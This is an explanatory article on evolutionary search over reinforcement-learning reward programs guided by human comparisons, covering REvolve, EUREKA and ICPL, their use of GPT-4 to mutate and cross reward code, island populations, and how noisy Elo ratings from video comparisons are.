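# Evolutionary search over reward programs guided by human feedback

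## What is a reward program, and why would anyone evolve one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a simulated robot or car, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and somebody has to write the rule that produces it. A reward program is that rule written as code. Evolutionary search guided by human feedback is a way to find a good reward program without writing it by hand. A computer keeps a population of reward programs and trains an agent on each one. People watch the trained agents and pick the ones that behave better. A language model then rewrites the programs behind the preferred agents, and the cycle repeats.

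*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to simulated driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. Most people can tell a good driver from a bad one within about a minute, but very few could write a formula that does the same.

### How an agent learns from a number

At each moment the agent is in some state, which for a car might include its speed and its distance from the centre of the lane. The agent takes an action, such as turning the wheel. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) defines it by five items: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the reward function, and a discount factor that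 makes later rewards count for less. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. One recorded run of a policy is a rollout. Evaluators, the people who judge the agents, usually see rollouts as short video clips.

A reward program for a driving agent could be as short as this:

```python
def reward(speed, lane_offset, steering_change):
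    speed_term  = min(speed / 10.0, 1.0)           # full marks at 10 m/s
    lane_term   = 1.0 - min(abs(lane_offset), 1.0) # zero at 1 m off centre
    smooth_term = -abs(steering_change)            # penalty for jerky steering
    return 0.5 * speed_term + 0.3 * lane_term + 0.2 * smooth_term
```

None of the program's five lines rewards progress towards a destination, though the program looks sensible. A car that circles a large roundabout at 10 metres per second, centred in its lane and with the wheel at a constant angle, scores the maximum of 0.8 on every step for as long as the run lasts. A car that drives to a destination scores less because it has to slow down for junctions and turn the wheel.

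Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly through behaviour its designers did not want. A designer who spots the circling can add a term for progress along the route, retrain the agent, and look for the next flaw in the reward. Reward design has mostly worked this way. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey by Booth and colleagues in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their final rewards were sub-optimal.

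### Reward trains, fitness judges

The search for a better reward has a formal statement, the reward design problem. It has four parts:

- a world model, which consists of the states, the actions and the rules by which actions change states;
- a set of reward functions to choose from;
- a learning algorithm, which turns a reward function R into a trained policy π(R);
- a fitness function F, which scores how good the resulting behaviour is.

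The goal is to find the reward function whose trained policy has the highest expected fitness:

```
R* = argmax over R of E[ F(θ) ],   where θ is a rollout of π(R)
```

Reward and fitness are easy to confuse because both are numbers assigned to behaviour. The agent learns from the reward, while the fitness is a score of the resulting agent, which never sees it. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, observe that conventional reinforcement learning uses one function for both roles.

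Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that the best reward function need not be a copy of the fitness function. They put an agent in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with probability 0.1 per step. They tried 3,240 reward functions and let agents learn under each for a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

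The simplest reward, which gave points for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best function gave a hungry agent −0.05 when it was thirsty and −0.01 when it was not, so it penalised thirst by 0.04 even though the fitness function ignored thirst. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some other functions rewarded relief from thirst so heavily that the agents did not eat often enough.

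In another experiment, food appeared in boxes only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function favoured opening boxes from the start, so the agents already knew how to open them when the food appeared.

Bratman and colleagues argue that a reward that differs from the designer's goal can serve that goal better because real learners have limits. Such a reward helps only an agent that explores too little, plans too shallowly or runs out of time. An agent with unlimited capability would do just as well if rewarded directly for the goal. A reward program is therefore good or bad only in combination with a particular learner. Ma and colleagues make the same point about modern training, where the same reward can perform very differently when the settings change.

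The definition of fitness has changed slightly since 2009, when Singh and colleagues scored the agent over its whole life, including the early period when it performed poorly. Hazra and colleagues train each policy until it stops improving and score only the finished behaviour, so learning speed doesn't directly count towards fitness.

The search has two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy on a fixed reward program, and the outer loop changes the reward programs. The loops cannot be nested the other way, because a learner has nothing to optimise until it has a reward. The outer loop needs a lot of compute, since testing each reward program takes a complete training run.

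Bratman and colleagues asked whether a designer does better to use some of the available computation on such a nested search or to use all of it on training against the objective directly. The nested search did better in several small test domains and in the board game Othello. Direct training was possible in those cases because the objective was a formula that a computer could evaluate at every step. It is mostly impractical when the objective depends on people's judgment, because no one can sit through a whole training run and score every action.

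### Why the outer loop is evolutionary

Most machine learning improves a system by following a gradient. For each adjustable number, an algorithm computes which small change would raise the score and makes it. This works for the inner loop but not for the outer one, which searches over reward programs, because a program either has a line about progress along the route or lacks it, with no small step between the two. The score also comes from a person who has watched a video, so an algorithm can't compute its gradient. Takagi (2001) makes this point in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, a survey of about 250 papers, writing that optimisers cannot use "the gradient information of our mental psychological space".

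Some reward searches can use gradients. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a gradient method for rewards with formal convergence guarantees. According to Bratman and colleagues, the method requires the reward to vary smoothly with a set of parameters and the agent's behaviour to vary smoothly with the reward. Free-form code judged by people meets neither condition in any usable way.

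An evolutionary algorithm needs much less, only a score for each candidate, where a candidate is one reward program together with the policy trained on it. The algorithm keeps a set of candidates, called a population. Selection determines which candidates survive and which become parents, with better odds for higher scores. Mutation makes a changed copy of one parent, for example by doubling the weight on smooth steering. Crossover builds a child from two parents, perhaps with the lane term of one and the speed term of the other.

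*Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) uses the biological distinction between the genotype, which is the inherited information, and the phenotype, which is the individual that grows from it. Selection acts on phenotypes, while variation acts on genotypes. For reward programs, the code is the genotype and the trained agent's behaviour is the phenotype. Evaluators therefore judge the driving and may never see the code that the edits change. A whole training run separates an edit from the resulting behaviour, and a small edit can produce a large change in behaviour or none at all.

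### Why people do the judging

Someone still has to supply the fitness function. Hazra and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg dilemma" because designers who could write a good formula for fitness could arguably write a good reward just as easily, leaving little to search for.

This is too strong as a general claim. In the hunger and thirst experiment, the fitness function was trivial to write, but the best reward was not obvious. The same holds for many robotics tasks. Ma and colleagues worked on two-handed manipulation tasks where fitness was a simple check for success or failure, and the hard part was writing a reward that reflected partial progress. The dilemma does apply where no such check exists. Driving is the clearest case, because a car can reach its destination without a collision and still frighten its passengers.

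For tasks like that, Hazra and colleagues cite Polanyi's paradox, the observation that we know more than we can tell. Takagi reports an experiment that offers a little evidence on this point. People lit a computer-generated figure to create a given impression, either by adjusting three lights by hand or by picking favourites from options that an evolutionary algorithm bred. The evolutionary method helped people with little or no design experience but gave experienced designers no significant advantage, since they knew what they wanted and how to get it. By analogy, human judges should help most where nobody has the skill to write the reward directly, and much less where an expert could write it.

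Using people as the fitness function also creates a gap between measured and true fitness that a formula for success does not have. The measured fitness is the score evaluators give, while the true fitness, which nobody observes directly, is how good the behaviour is by the standard the designers care about.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a better-known way to train on human judgement, fits a neural network to people's preferences and uses that network's output as the reward. Hazra and colleagues argue that evolved programs don't need this extra model and that people can read them. Readability is a modest advantage. The driving program above is only five lines long, yet a reader could easily approve it without thinking of roundabouts.

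### Two older lines of work

The method joins two research traditions. One is breeding things by eye, which began with a program Richard Dawkins wrote for his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, he recalls that nine numerical genes controlled the shape of a branching figure. The screen showed a parent among slightly altered offspring, and the user clicked on the one to breed from next. After enough generations, the figures looked like insects or flowers. Bullock (2006), in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, points out that the program was unusual because the user applied the selection pressure by hand and left the variation to chance. Selection pressure is how strongly the choice of parents favours candidates with high scores.

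Sims went from breeding numbers to breeding programs. The genotypes were expressions in the programming language Lisp that computed a colour for each pixel of an image. The user looked at 20 to 40 images at a time and chose one or two to reproduce. Sims had a person choose because a computer could not easily measure whether a picture was any good.

In 2001 Takagi defined the field as evolutionary computation with a human user in place of the fitness function. In one project, children chose the Lego robots whose movements they liked best, and nine robots over five to seven generations were enough to produce interesting behaviour. The children were selecting the robots' controllers directly, without a reward function or reinforcement learning. Takagi also identified the main obstacle as human fatigue, which usually limited a search to 10 or 20 generations.

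The other tradition searched for rewards without having people score them. Singh and colleagues had tried every reward function on a list. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with genetic programming, which is evolution applied to programs, and found a reward for the same hunger and thirst task that beat the best one from the exhaustive search. Irrelevant input variables slowed the search only a little. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, then identified three cases where the approach should help most: when the agent faces many different environments, when the environment changes, and when the agent has little time to learn. W. Langdon, who compiles a bibliography of genetic programming, comments that the gain seems slight in the unchanging version of the task and larger in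 the other cases. These studies still measured fitness by counting time steps without hunger.

### What language models changed

Random variation works for a drawing with nine genes, but in ordinary software, as Bullock remarks, a few random mutations are likely to be catastrophic. Sims avoided this problem by using a restricted language in which most functions took and returned images, and a mutation that swapped one function for another also corrected the number and type of its inputs. A reward program in Python has no such protection, so deleting a random line will probably make it crash.

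A language model can read the program, the task description and the evaluators' comments, then propose the sort of edit a programmer might make. Hazra and colleagues contrast the blind search of traditional evolutionary algorithms with the use of language models as "intelligent operators" for mutation and crossover. Ma and colleagues show edits to a reward program for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. One edit raises a constant in the rotation term from 20 to 30. Another fixes the distance term, which originally gave more reward as the fingertips moved away from the object. The third adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast and reweights the total. Random mutation would be unlikely to produce a working version of this third edit.

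Even so, the new penalty has a flaw. It applies once the spin passes a threshold, but it is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the spin gets faster. One unit past the threshold, it is below 1% of its peak, so it barely penalizes the fastest spins. The code runs, and the variable is named as if the penalty worked. Someone judging the hand from a video would not find the mistake unless it changed how the hand moved.

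## How does one generation of the search run?

Each generation in REvolve starts with 16 new reward programs. A computer trains a driving policy on each program, and ten people compare videos of the results. Some of the programs then enter a database, which supplies the parents of the next 16. Hazra and colleagues ran five generations in the first version of their paper and seven in the version that appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

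The driving takes place in AirSim, a realistic simulator. At each step, the policy receives images from a camera on the car and sensor readings such as velocity, then picks one of 66 steering and throttle actions. The task is to keep driving through a city for 1,000 steps. A collision or a speed outside the permitted range ends the run early.

### Writing the first programs

The first 16 programs have no parents, so GPT-4 writes them from a description of the task and a list of variables, such as the car's speed, whether it has hit something, and the distance to whatever is ahead. Each program returns a total reward and a breakdown by term. The breakdown shows how much of the reward came from, for example, keeping a safe distance.

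The choice of variables matters because evolution cannot produce a reward term for progress along the route if none of the listed variables bears on it. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge that reward design assumes access to the right variables, but argue that a real car could get them from instruments such as its speedometer and odometer.

They also gave the variables unusual names and kept the simulator's name out of the prompt, so that GPT-4 would be less likely to reproduce memorised reward code. GPT-4 can still use its general knowledge of driving, which is the reason for using it.

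### Training and judging

Training takes up most of each generation. Each policy trains for 500,000 steps, which takes about 50 hours. The team had 16 GPUs for the 16 policies, so at one GPU per policy, training uses roughly 800 GPU-hours per generation.

The evaluators then watch pairs of clips from different policies, each clip 30 to 40 seconds long. They choose the clip with the better driving or call a tie. They also tick boxes to mark which aspects of the driving were satisfactory and which need improvement. Each of the ten evaluators judges 20 pairs, so a generation gets 200 comparisons, and each person sees 20 to 27 minutes of footage.

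Elo, a rating method from chess, turns the choices into a fitness score for each policy. The ticked boxes become a short text. The database stores the score and the text with the reward program that produced the policy.

The same loop can run without people. In a variant called REvolve Auto, a hand-written formula computes fitness from collisions, speed and distance covered, and statistics collected on each reward term during training replace the human comments.

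### Choosing parents and rewriting them

From the second generation on, the algorithm makes every new program from old ones. For each of the 16 places, it first picks mutation or crossover with equal probability. It then picks one of 13 sub-populations, with better odds for those with higher average scores. Finally, it picks one parent from that sub-population for a mutation, or two for a crossover, again with better odds for higher scores.

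A higher-scoring parent's advantage depends on the formula that turns scores into probabilities, but the published pseudocode specifies only weighted sampling. If the algorithm used raw Elo ratings as weights, selection would be very weak, because a parent rated 1,600 would be drawn over one rated 1,400 only 53% of the time.

Hazra and colleagues give GPT-4 the code of the chosen parents and the evaluators' comments on them. They prompt it to change a single reward term for a mutation, or to combine the best-performing terms of the two parents for a crossover.

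Suppose the parent is the five-line driving program from the start of the previous section, with terms for speed, lane position and smooth steering, and that evaluators who watched the resulting car complained of jerky steering. The program's penalty for jerky steering is too weak. If a steering change of 1 means turning the wheel from centre to full lock, a car that twitches its wheel by a tenth of that on every step loses 0.02 of reward per step, while a car that sits 10 centimetres off centre loses 0.03. The agent can therefore earn more reward by twitching constantly to stay centred.

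A mutation in response to the comment could look like this, where `recent_changes` holds the sizes of the last ten steering changes:

```python
def reward(speed, lane_offset, recent_changes):
    speed_term  = min(speed / 10.0, 1.0)
    lane_term   = 1.0 - min(abs(lane_offset), 1.0)
    smooth_term = exp(-20 * mean(recent_changes))   # the only term that changed
    return 0.5 * speed_term + 0.3 * lane_term + 0.2 * smooth_term
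```

The penalty for constant twitching is now 0.17 per step, more than eight times what it was, so the agent gets more reward by staying slightly off centre. The child program still gives full reward to a car that circles a roundabout forever, because nobody complained about that.

For a crossover, suppose the mutated program later shares a sub-population with a second program. The second one produced a car that weaves about but does reach its destination:

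```python
def reward(progress, collision):
    progress_term  = min(progress, 1.0)             # metres gained along the route
    collision_term = -5.0 if collision else 0.0
    return progress_term + collision_term
```

GPT-4 could combine the two programs like this:

```python
def reward(lane_offset, recent_changes, progress, collision):
    progress_term  = min(progress, 1.0)                   # from the second parent
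    collision_term = -5.0 if collision else 0.0           # from the second parent
    lane_term      = 1.0 - min(abs(lane_offset), 1.0)     # from the first parent
    smooth_term    = exp(-20 * mean(recent_changes))      # from the first parent
    return (0.5 * progress_term + 0.3 * lane_term
            + 0.2 * smooth_term + collision_term)
```

Circling the roundabout now earns 0.5 per step, and driving along the route earns up to 1. But a car parked in the middle of its lane also earns 0.5 per step, with little risk of a crash, so a weak learner might learn to just park. Evaluators would presumably vote against a parked car, and the next round of comments could lead to a fix.

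In one mutation that Hazra and colleagues illustrate, GPT-4 replaces a smoothness term based on how fast the car is rotating with one based on the average change in steering. In their crossover example, one parent subtracts 100 for a collision and the other subtracts 1. The child takes the larger penalty from the first parent and the speed and distance terms from the second.

The crossover child then limits the total to between −1 and 1. The distance term equals 1 whenever the 20 metres ahead are clear, and the speed term is always positive. On an open road the total therefore reaches the upper limit at any speed, and the agent gets no extra reward for driving at the right speed. The illustration leaves out some lines, so the full program might include a penalty that prevents this. If it doesn't, the car could easily end up crawling along an empty street, which evaluators can spot without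 reading any code.

### Who gets into the database

A new program joins its parents' sub-population if its score is at least the average there. For example, if a sub-population has two members, rated 1,520 and 1,480, the average is 1,500. A newcomer rated 1,505 gets in, but one rated 1,490 does not, even though it scores higher than one of the current members. The procedure never removes old members, even those below the average, but they become less likely to be parents as better programs arrive.

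Hazra and colleagues set the bar for joining at the average score, rather than the best, to keep the population diverse. They also say this rule makes each sub-population's average rise steadily. A newcomer can't lower the average when it joins, but the average can fall later if new comparisons reduce existing members' Elo ratings or a low-rated program moves in from another sub-population.

The procedure stops after the planned number of generations, or earlier if a policy scores as well as a human driver. It returns the highest-scoring policy in the database. Hazra and colleagues note that this policy is the best by the evaluators' ratings but may not be optimal.

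### Thirteen sub-populations for sixteen programs

The search splits programs into sub-populations, often called islands, because in a single pool the descendants of one good early design could crowd out other designs before those had time to improve. Programs breed mostly within their own island and occasionally migrate to another.

The islands hold very few programs at the start. Spreading 16 programs as evenly as possible over 13 islands puts one program on ten islands and two on the other three. Hazra and colleagues describe the assignment as random. If each program is placed independently, three or four islands will typically start out empty.

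Crossover needs two parents from the same island, and most islands can't supply them in the first round of breeding. The pseudocode doesn't handle this case. An implementation could fall back on mutation, take a parent from another island or use the same parent twice, and these options lead to quite different searches. With the even spread and each island equally likely to be chosen, falling back on mutation would make about 88% of the first round's children mutations, instead of the 50% implied by the settings. Migration could bring a second parent to an island, but the pseudocode omits it too, and the text specifies only that it happens periodically.

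The admission rule is also stricter than intended at this stage. On an island with one member, the average score is that member's score, so a child has to match or beat its own parent. Hazra and colleagues chose the average over the maximum to avoid this kind of requirement.

The islands fill slowly. Even if the database accepted every new program from seven further rounds of 16, it would hold 128 programs, fewer than ten per island. For the first generation or two, REvolve therefore works more like a dozen or so small parallel searches, each improving one or two programs, than like a breeding population.

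### Votes and comments do different jobs

Hazra and colleagues extend the fitness function to return text as well as a number. The number comes from the evaluators' choices and affects which programs enter the database and which become parents. The text comes from the boxes the evaluators tick and goes into GPT-4's prompt, where it affects what the next edit changes.

A mistaken vote can do more lasting harm than mistaken feedback. If evaluators blame the steering when the problem is the braking, GPT-4 will probably edit the wrong term, which wastes a training run of about 50 hours. But the resulting child still has to win enough votes to enter the population. A mistaken vote can admit a poor program that goes on to have children, or permanently exclude a good one.

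Evaluators can vote against a car for any reason, but their comments are limited to the checkboxes the experimenters included. If no checkbox covers progress toward a destination, a car that keeps circling a roundabout will lose votes, but the feedback given to GPT-4 won't include the reason.

Several edits can also address the same complaint. In the worked example, GPT-4 could instead have fixed the jerky steering by relaxing the lane term, since the agent was twitching the wheel to stay centred, and the comment gives no reason to prefer either edit.

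On the project's website, Hazra and colleagues suggest that people could also edit the code directly, by inspecting the terms of a finished reward program and adjusting them to meet safety standards. They would do this after the search has ended.

### EUREKA rewrites a single winner

EUREKA, the earlier system by Ma and colleagues, also trains 16 policies per round, but it carries only one program forward. A round works as follows:

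1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the available variables, and writes 16 reward programs independently of each other.
2. The computer trains a policy on each program that runs and scores it with a fitness formula for the task.
3. The program with the highest score becomes the parent, and EUREKA drops the other 15.
4. GPT-4 receives the parent's code with a summary of how training went, and writes 16 new versions.

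One reason to write 16 programs at once is that some may crash. If each had an even chance of crashing, all 16 would crash only about once in 65,000 rounds. At least one of the first 16 ran in every environment Ma and colleagues tried.

The summary, called reward reflection, takes the place of the evaluators' comments in REvolve. It lists the value of each reward term and the task score at several points during training. A collision penalty that goes from −1 to −0.8 to −0.4 suggests that the agent is learning to avoid collisions. A term that stays flat probably isn't teaching the agent anything, so GPT-4 might rescale or replace it. A video clip can't provide this information, but the statistics don't show whether the movement looks safe or natural unless the fitness formula measures that.

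Each run lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues carry out five independent runs per task, so they try up to 400 programs per task. Within a run, the best program from the latest round always becomes the next parent, even if an earlier round produced a better one. The algorithm separately stores the best program found so far and returns it at the end.

People can take part in EUREKA in two ways. A person can write the first reward program, which GPT-4 then improves as if it had come from the first round. Or a person can watch the agent and write a critique that replaces the automatic summary. Ma and colleagues used written critiques to teach a simulated humanoid to run. These critiques do the same job as the comments in REvolve, but the person writes freely instead of choosing from a list.

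### ICPL uses the loser as well

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), short for In-Context Preference Learning, describes a smaller loop in which the evaluator only makes choices. GPT-4 writes six reward programs per round, and the system asks for replacements until all six run. It then trains a policy with each program, and the evaluator watches one video per policy and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 receives the programs behind those two policies as examples of what to aim for and what to avoid. After five rounds, the evaluator picks the best of the five winners.

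Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing among the five winners takes another four, for a total of 49. REvolve uses 200 comparisons in a single generation but spreads them over ten people.

Yu and colleagues add three kinds of automatically generated information to GPT-4's prompt: the values of each reward term for the best and worst programs, the reward values from training for all past winners, and a second language model's description of what changed from each winner to the next. Unlike EUREKA, ICPL never shows GPT-4 a task score, even in the experiments where a computer replaced the person and used such a score to choose the best and worst programs.

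In ICPL, the evaluator's choice also takes the place of a comment, so GPT-4 has to infer from the two programs and their training records why the evaluator preferred one of them. If the programs differ in five terms, any of the five could explain a single choice. Later rounds can narrow down the reason, which is presumably why the prompt includes the history of past winners.

| | REvolve | EUREKA | ICPL |
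|---|---|---|---|
| Programs per round | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Rounds | 5 or 7 | 5, in each of 5 separate runs | 5 |
| Basis for the next round | parents drawn from the database, with better odds for higher scores | the best program of the latest round | the best and worst programs of the latest round, plus past winners |
| What people provide | choices between pairs of clips, and ticked comments | nothing, a first program or a written critique | the best and worst video |
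| Automatic feedback in the prompt | none in the version with human feedback | values of each term and the task score | values of each term, past changes and reward records |

### Does EUREKA count as evolutionary?

Ma and colleagues describe EUREKA as an evolutionary search. Its name is short for "Evolution-driven Universal REward Kit for Agent", and they call the rewriting step mutation. Hazra and colleagues disagree and call EUREKA a greedy search, meaning one that always takes the best option at hand and drops the rest. A comparison table in their conference slides labels EUREKA's strategy "Greedy Iterative" and REvolve's "Evolutionary". The table also lists EUREKA's feedback source as automated, although in one version of EUREKA a person writes the critique.

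The case for calling EUREKA evolutionary, as Ma and colleagues do, is stronger than the case against. EUREKA produces varied offspring, scores them and breeds from the fittest. Evolutionary algorithms with a single parent have been standard for decades, and a definition that excluded EUREKA would also have to exclude Dawkins's program.

Hazra and colleagues' concern about premature convergence is still reasonable as a point about search. A search converges prematurely when it settles on a decent design too early because it has thrown away the start of a better one. Suppose the second-best of 16 programs has an excellent lane term but a collision penalty that is too weak. EUREKA discards the lane term with the rest of the program. REvolve can keep the program in its database, and a later crossover can pass the lane term on to a new program. EUREKA can't do crossover because it never has two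 parents. Its five separate runs give it some variety, but they never exchange programs.

Hazra and colleagues also say that the greedy approach wastes resources by discarding weaker programs. This also applies partly to REvolve, because a new program that falls below its island's average is discarded along with its 50 hours of training. But EUREKA depends more on a single result, since one lucky score can determine the parent of all 16 programs in the next round.

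## How do human comparisons become a fitness score, and how noisy is it?

Two people can watch the same pair of clips and disagree, while a fitness formula always gives the same recording the same score. REvolve converts 200 human choices per generation into an Elo rating for each policy. The typical error in a rating is about 70 points, according to a rough calculation worked through below. With a 100-point lead, people are expected to prefer the leading policy 64% of the time.

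### Why people choose between clips instead of grading them

Evaluators choose between two clips instead of giving each a mark out of ten, because marks shift as the search improves. A car that merely stays on the road might get a seven in the first generation, when most cars crash, but a four a few generations later. Hazra and colleagues point out that evaluators would have to keep re-marking old policies as their standards changed. A choice between two clips stays usable, so each generation needs fewer new judgements. Choices also remove the difference between strict and generous markers, who can both pick the same clip.

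Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, argue for ratings over comparisons. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so it can't record how much better the preferred clip was or whether both were bad. Each answer also requires two clips. They cite a study by White and colleagues in which people found rating less effortful than comparing. Another option is to ask how strongly someone prefers a clip, and they cite work by Wilde and colleagues in which these graded choices outperformed plain ones.

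Selection depends mostly on which candidates are better, so simple choices between candidates suit an evolutionary search fairly well. These choices don't measure how good each candidate is, which matters most in a bad generation, when even the top-rated policy may still be bad.

### How the Elo update works

Every policy starts with a rating of 1,500. After each comparison, REvolve updates both ratings with two formulas, where σ is a rating and the result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie:

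```
E_A     = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A) / 400))
new σ_A = σ_A + 32 × (result − E_A)
```

E_A is the expected result for policy A, given the current ratings. The number 32, usually written K, sets how far one comparison can move a rating.

If A has a rating of 1,600 and B has 1,400, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10 to that power is 0.316, so E_A = 1/1.316 = 0.76. If the evaluator prefers A, A gains 32 × 0.24 = 7.7 points and B loses 7.7. If the evaluator prefers B, A loses 24.3 points and B gains 24.3, a larger change because that result was less expected. If they tie, A loses 8.3 points and B gains 8.3.

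Elo has a close relative in statistics, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each policy has a fixed strength θ, and that the probability of A beating B depends only on the difference:

```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))
```

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes the usual way to fit the model, which is to find the strengths that make the full set of recorded choices most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The formula 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × θ then converts each strength θ to the Elo scale, so one unit of θ equals about 174 points.

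The two methods are closely related. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that the Elo update is a step-by-step version of the same fit. After each match, the update moves the two ratings in the direction that makes the result more likely. The equivalence is exact only when the predicted result follows the S-shaped logistic curve, as it does in REvolve's formula.

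### Ratings show relative standing only

The winner of a comparison gains exactly as many rating points as the loser loses. Sixteen policies that each start at 1,500 will therefore always total 24,000 points, however well they drive. If every policy improved by the same amount, no rating would change.

To put different generations on one scale, Hazra and colleagues also compare new policies with old ones and update all the ratings at the end of each generation. They liken the problem to ranking the chess champions Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, who never played each other in their primes. New policies can still be compared with those from the first generation, because a computer can replay a stored policy at any time.

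The same limit applies between separate searches. A rating of 1,600 in a REvolve run can't be compared with 1,600 in a EUREKA run unless evaluators judge policies from the two runs against each other. Hazra and colleagues say this is why their progress charts use a hand-written fitness formula instead of Elo. Including a few fixed clips, such as a recording of a human driver, in every generation's comparisons would be a simple remedy. Progress would then be measured by the growing share of wins against those clips.

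### The order of the matches changes the result

Suppose two policies, both starting with an Elo rating of 1,500, meet ten times and win five each. If the first policy wins the first five matches and loses the last five, it ends about 50 points behind. If the order is reversed, it ends about 50 points ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit would rate the policies equally in both cases because it uses all ten results at once.

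Weighting recent games more heavily makes sense in chess because players improve and decline. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which ranks language models, argues that match order shouldn't matter for a model with fixed weights, since its performance doesn't change between matches. The same is true of a policy after training. *GenAI Arena* (2024), a site where people vote on AI-generated images and videos, adopted Bradley–Terry because match order was significantly affecting its Elo ratings. REvolve's published formulas update ratings sequentially. Fitting all the comparisons at once instead would not require people to view anything more.

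Sequential Elo also converges slowly. By Szczecinski's approximation, a rating approaches its proper level with a time constant of 4 × 174 / K matches, or about 22 when K is 32. After 25 matches, a newcomer has covered about 68% of the distance. A policy whose proper rating is 1,700 would be rated about 1,637 on average, and one whose proper rating is 1,300 would be rated about 1,363. Szczecinski's rule of thumb is to wait two to three time constants, or about 43 to 65 matches here. He applied the same analysis to six years of FIFA's men's football rankings and found that most national teams' ratings had not settled.

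An Elo rating keeps fluctuating even after it settles. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) proves that Elo ratings converge to a spread of values, which narrows to a point only as K shrinks towards zero. With K at 32, Szczecinski's formula gives a standard deviation of about 53 points, so one policy would need a lead of about 75 points for an 84% chance that it is really better.

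### How precise is a rating after one generation?

A batch fit avoids the problems with order and speed, so it gives a fairer idea of how much information the votes contain. If REvolve's 200 comparisons are spread evenly over its 16 policies, the precision works out like this:

```
comparisons per generation       10 × 20 = 200
appearances per policy           2 × 200 / 16 = 25
standard error of the win share  √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10
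rating points per unit of share  4 × 400 / ln 10 ≈ 695
standard error of the rating     0.10 × 695 ≈ 70 points
```

The third line gives the spread in the win share, using the usual formula for 25 coin tosses. A policy with a true win rate of 50% will typically win between 40% and 60% of its 25 comparisons. The fourth line converts the win share into Elo points, using the slope of the logistic curve at its midpoint.

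The estimate assumes that the judgements are independent, that the policies are evenly matched, that the opponents' ratings are already known, and that nobody reuses matches from earlier generations. Most of these assumptions are generous:

- The opponents' ratings are uncertain too, and selection depends on gaps between policies. If each of the 120 possible pairs appears equally often, the standard error of a gap is about 95 points. For a lead to be twice its standard error, people would have to prefer the better policy about three times in four.
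- Lopsided matches carry less information. If a policy wins 90% of its comparisons, the standard error of its rating rises to about 116 points.
- Reusing old matches makes old policies' ratings more precise, but a newcomer has no old matches. If every comparison paired a newcomer with an older policy, each newcomer would appear only 12 or 13 times, and its standard error would be about 98 points.

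In the earlier example of the database's admission rule, 15 points separated a newcomer that got in from one that didn't. An error of 70 points is large enough to hide that difference. Halving the error would take four times as many comparisons, or 800 per generation.

### Four sources of noise

The coin-toss formula treats all randomness alike, but it comes from different places:

| Source | Example | What averages it out |
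|---|---|---|
| One evaluator's inconsistency | the same person would pick the other clip tomorrow | more comparisons |
| Disagreement between evaluators | one person values speed, another comfort | more evaluators |
| The clip | 35 seconds that happen to contain no junction | more clips per policy |
| The training run | the same reward program, trained again, produces a worse driver | more training runs per program |

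Collecting more votes helps with all four only if each vote involves a new person, a new clip and a new training run. Otherwise the votes are not independent, and a standard correction for repeated measurements multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of votes that share a person, clip or training run and r is the correlation between them.

In REvolve's design, each evaluator sees a given policy two or three times on average, so correlation between the same evaluator's judgments adds little noise. A correlation of 0.2 would raise the standard error from 70 points to about 79. Reusing clips could add much more noise. If all 25 comparisons used the same clip of a policy, a correlation of only 0.1 between them would raise the standard error to about 128.

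The clip also has to be long enough to judge. Kharyal and colleagues found that 50 steps were too short for people to assess a one-legged hopping robot, and settled on clips of up to 200 steps. Clips ended early if the robot fell, so viewers could partly judge quality from their length.

Votes can't reduce the luck of the training run at all, because all 25 comparisons concern the one policy trained on a reward program.

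### How often do people agree?

Agreement is high when the question is narrow. In *AlignDiff* (2023), a study of steering simulated robots by human preferences, three annotators judged the same 100 pairs of videos of a walking robot, with the option to call a pair equal. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which all three gave the same answer.

| Question | All pairs | Leaving out answers of "equal" |
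|---|---|---|
| Which moves faster? | 84% | 99% |
| Which holds its torso higher? | 77% | 91% |
| Which takes longer strides? | 81% | 93% |
| Which favours its left leg more? | 79% | 97% |
| Which moves more like a human? | 72% | 86% |

Much of the disagreement was about whether there was any meaningful difference. When annotators chose one option over the other, they rarely contradicted each other. Even the 86% for human-like movement is what you would get if each person independently agreed with the consensus about 95% of the time.

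*Video Action Differencing* (2025) found something similar with videos of people performing actions. A second annotator checked a quarter of the answers and picked the opposite side in only 2% of cases. Each action originally had only one annotator because people differ on what counts as a significant difference.

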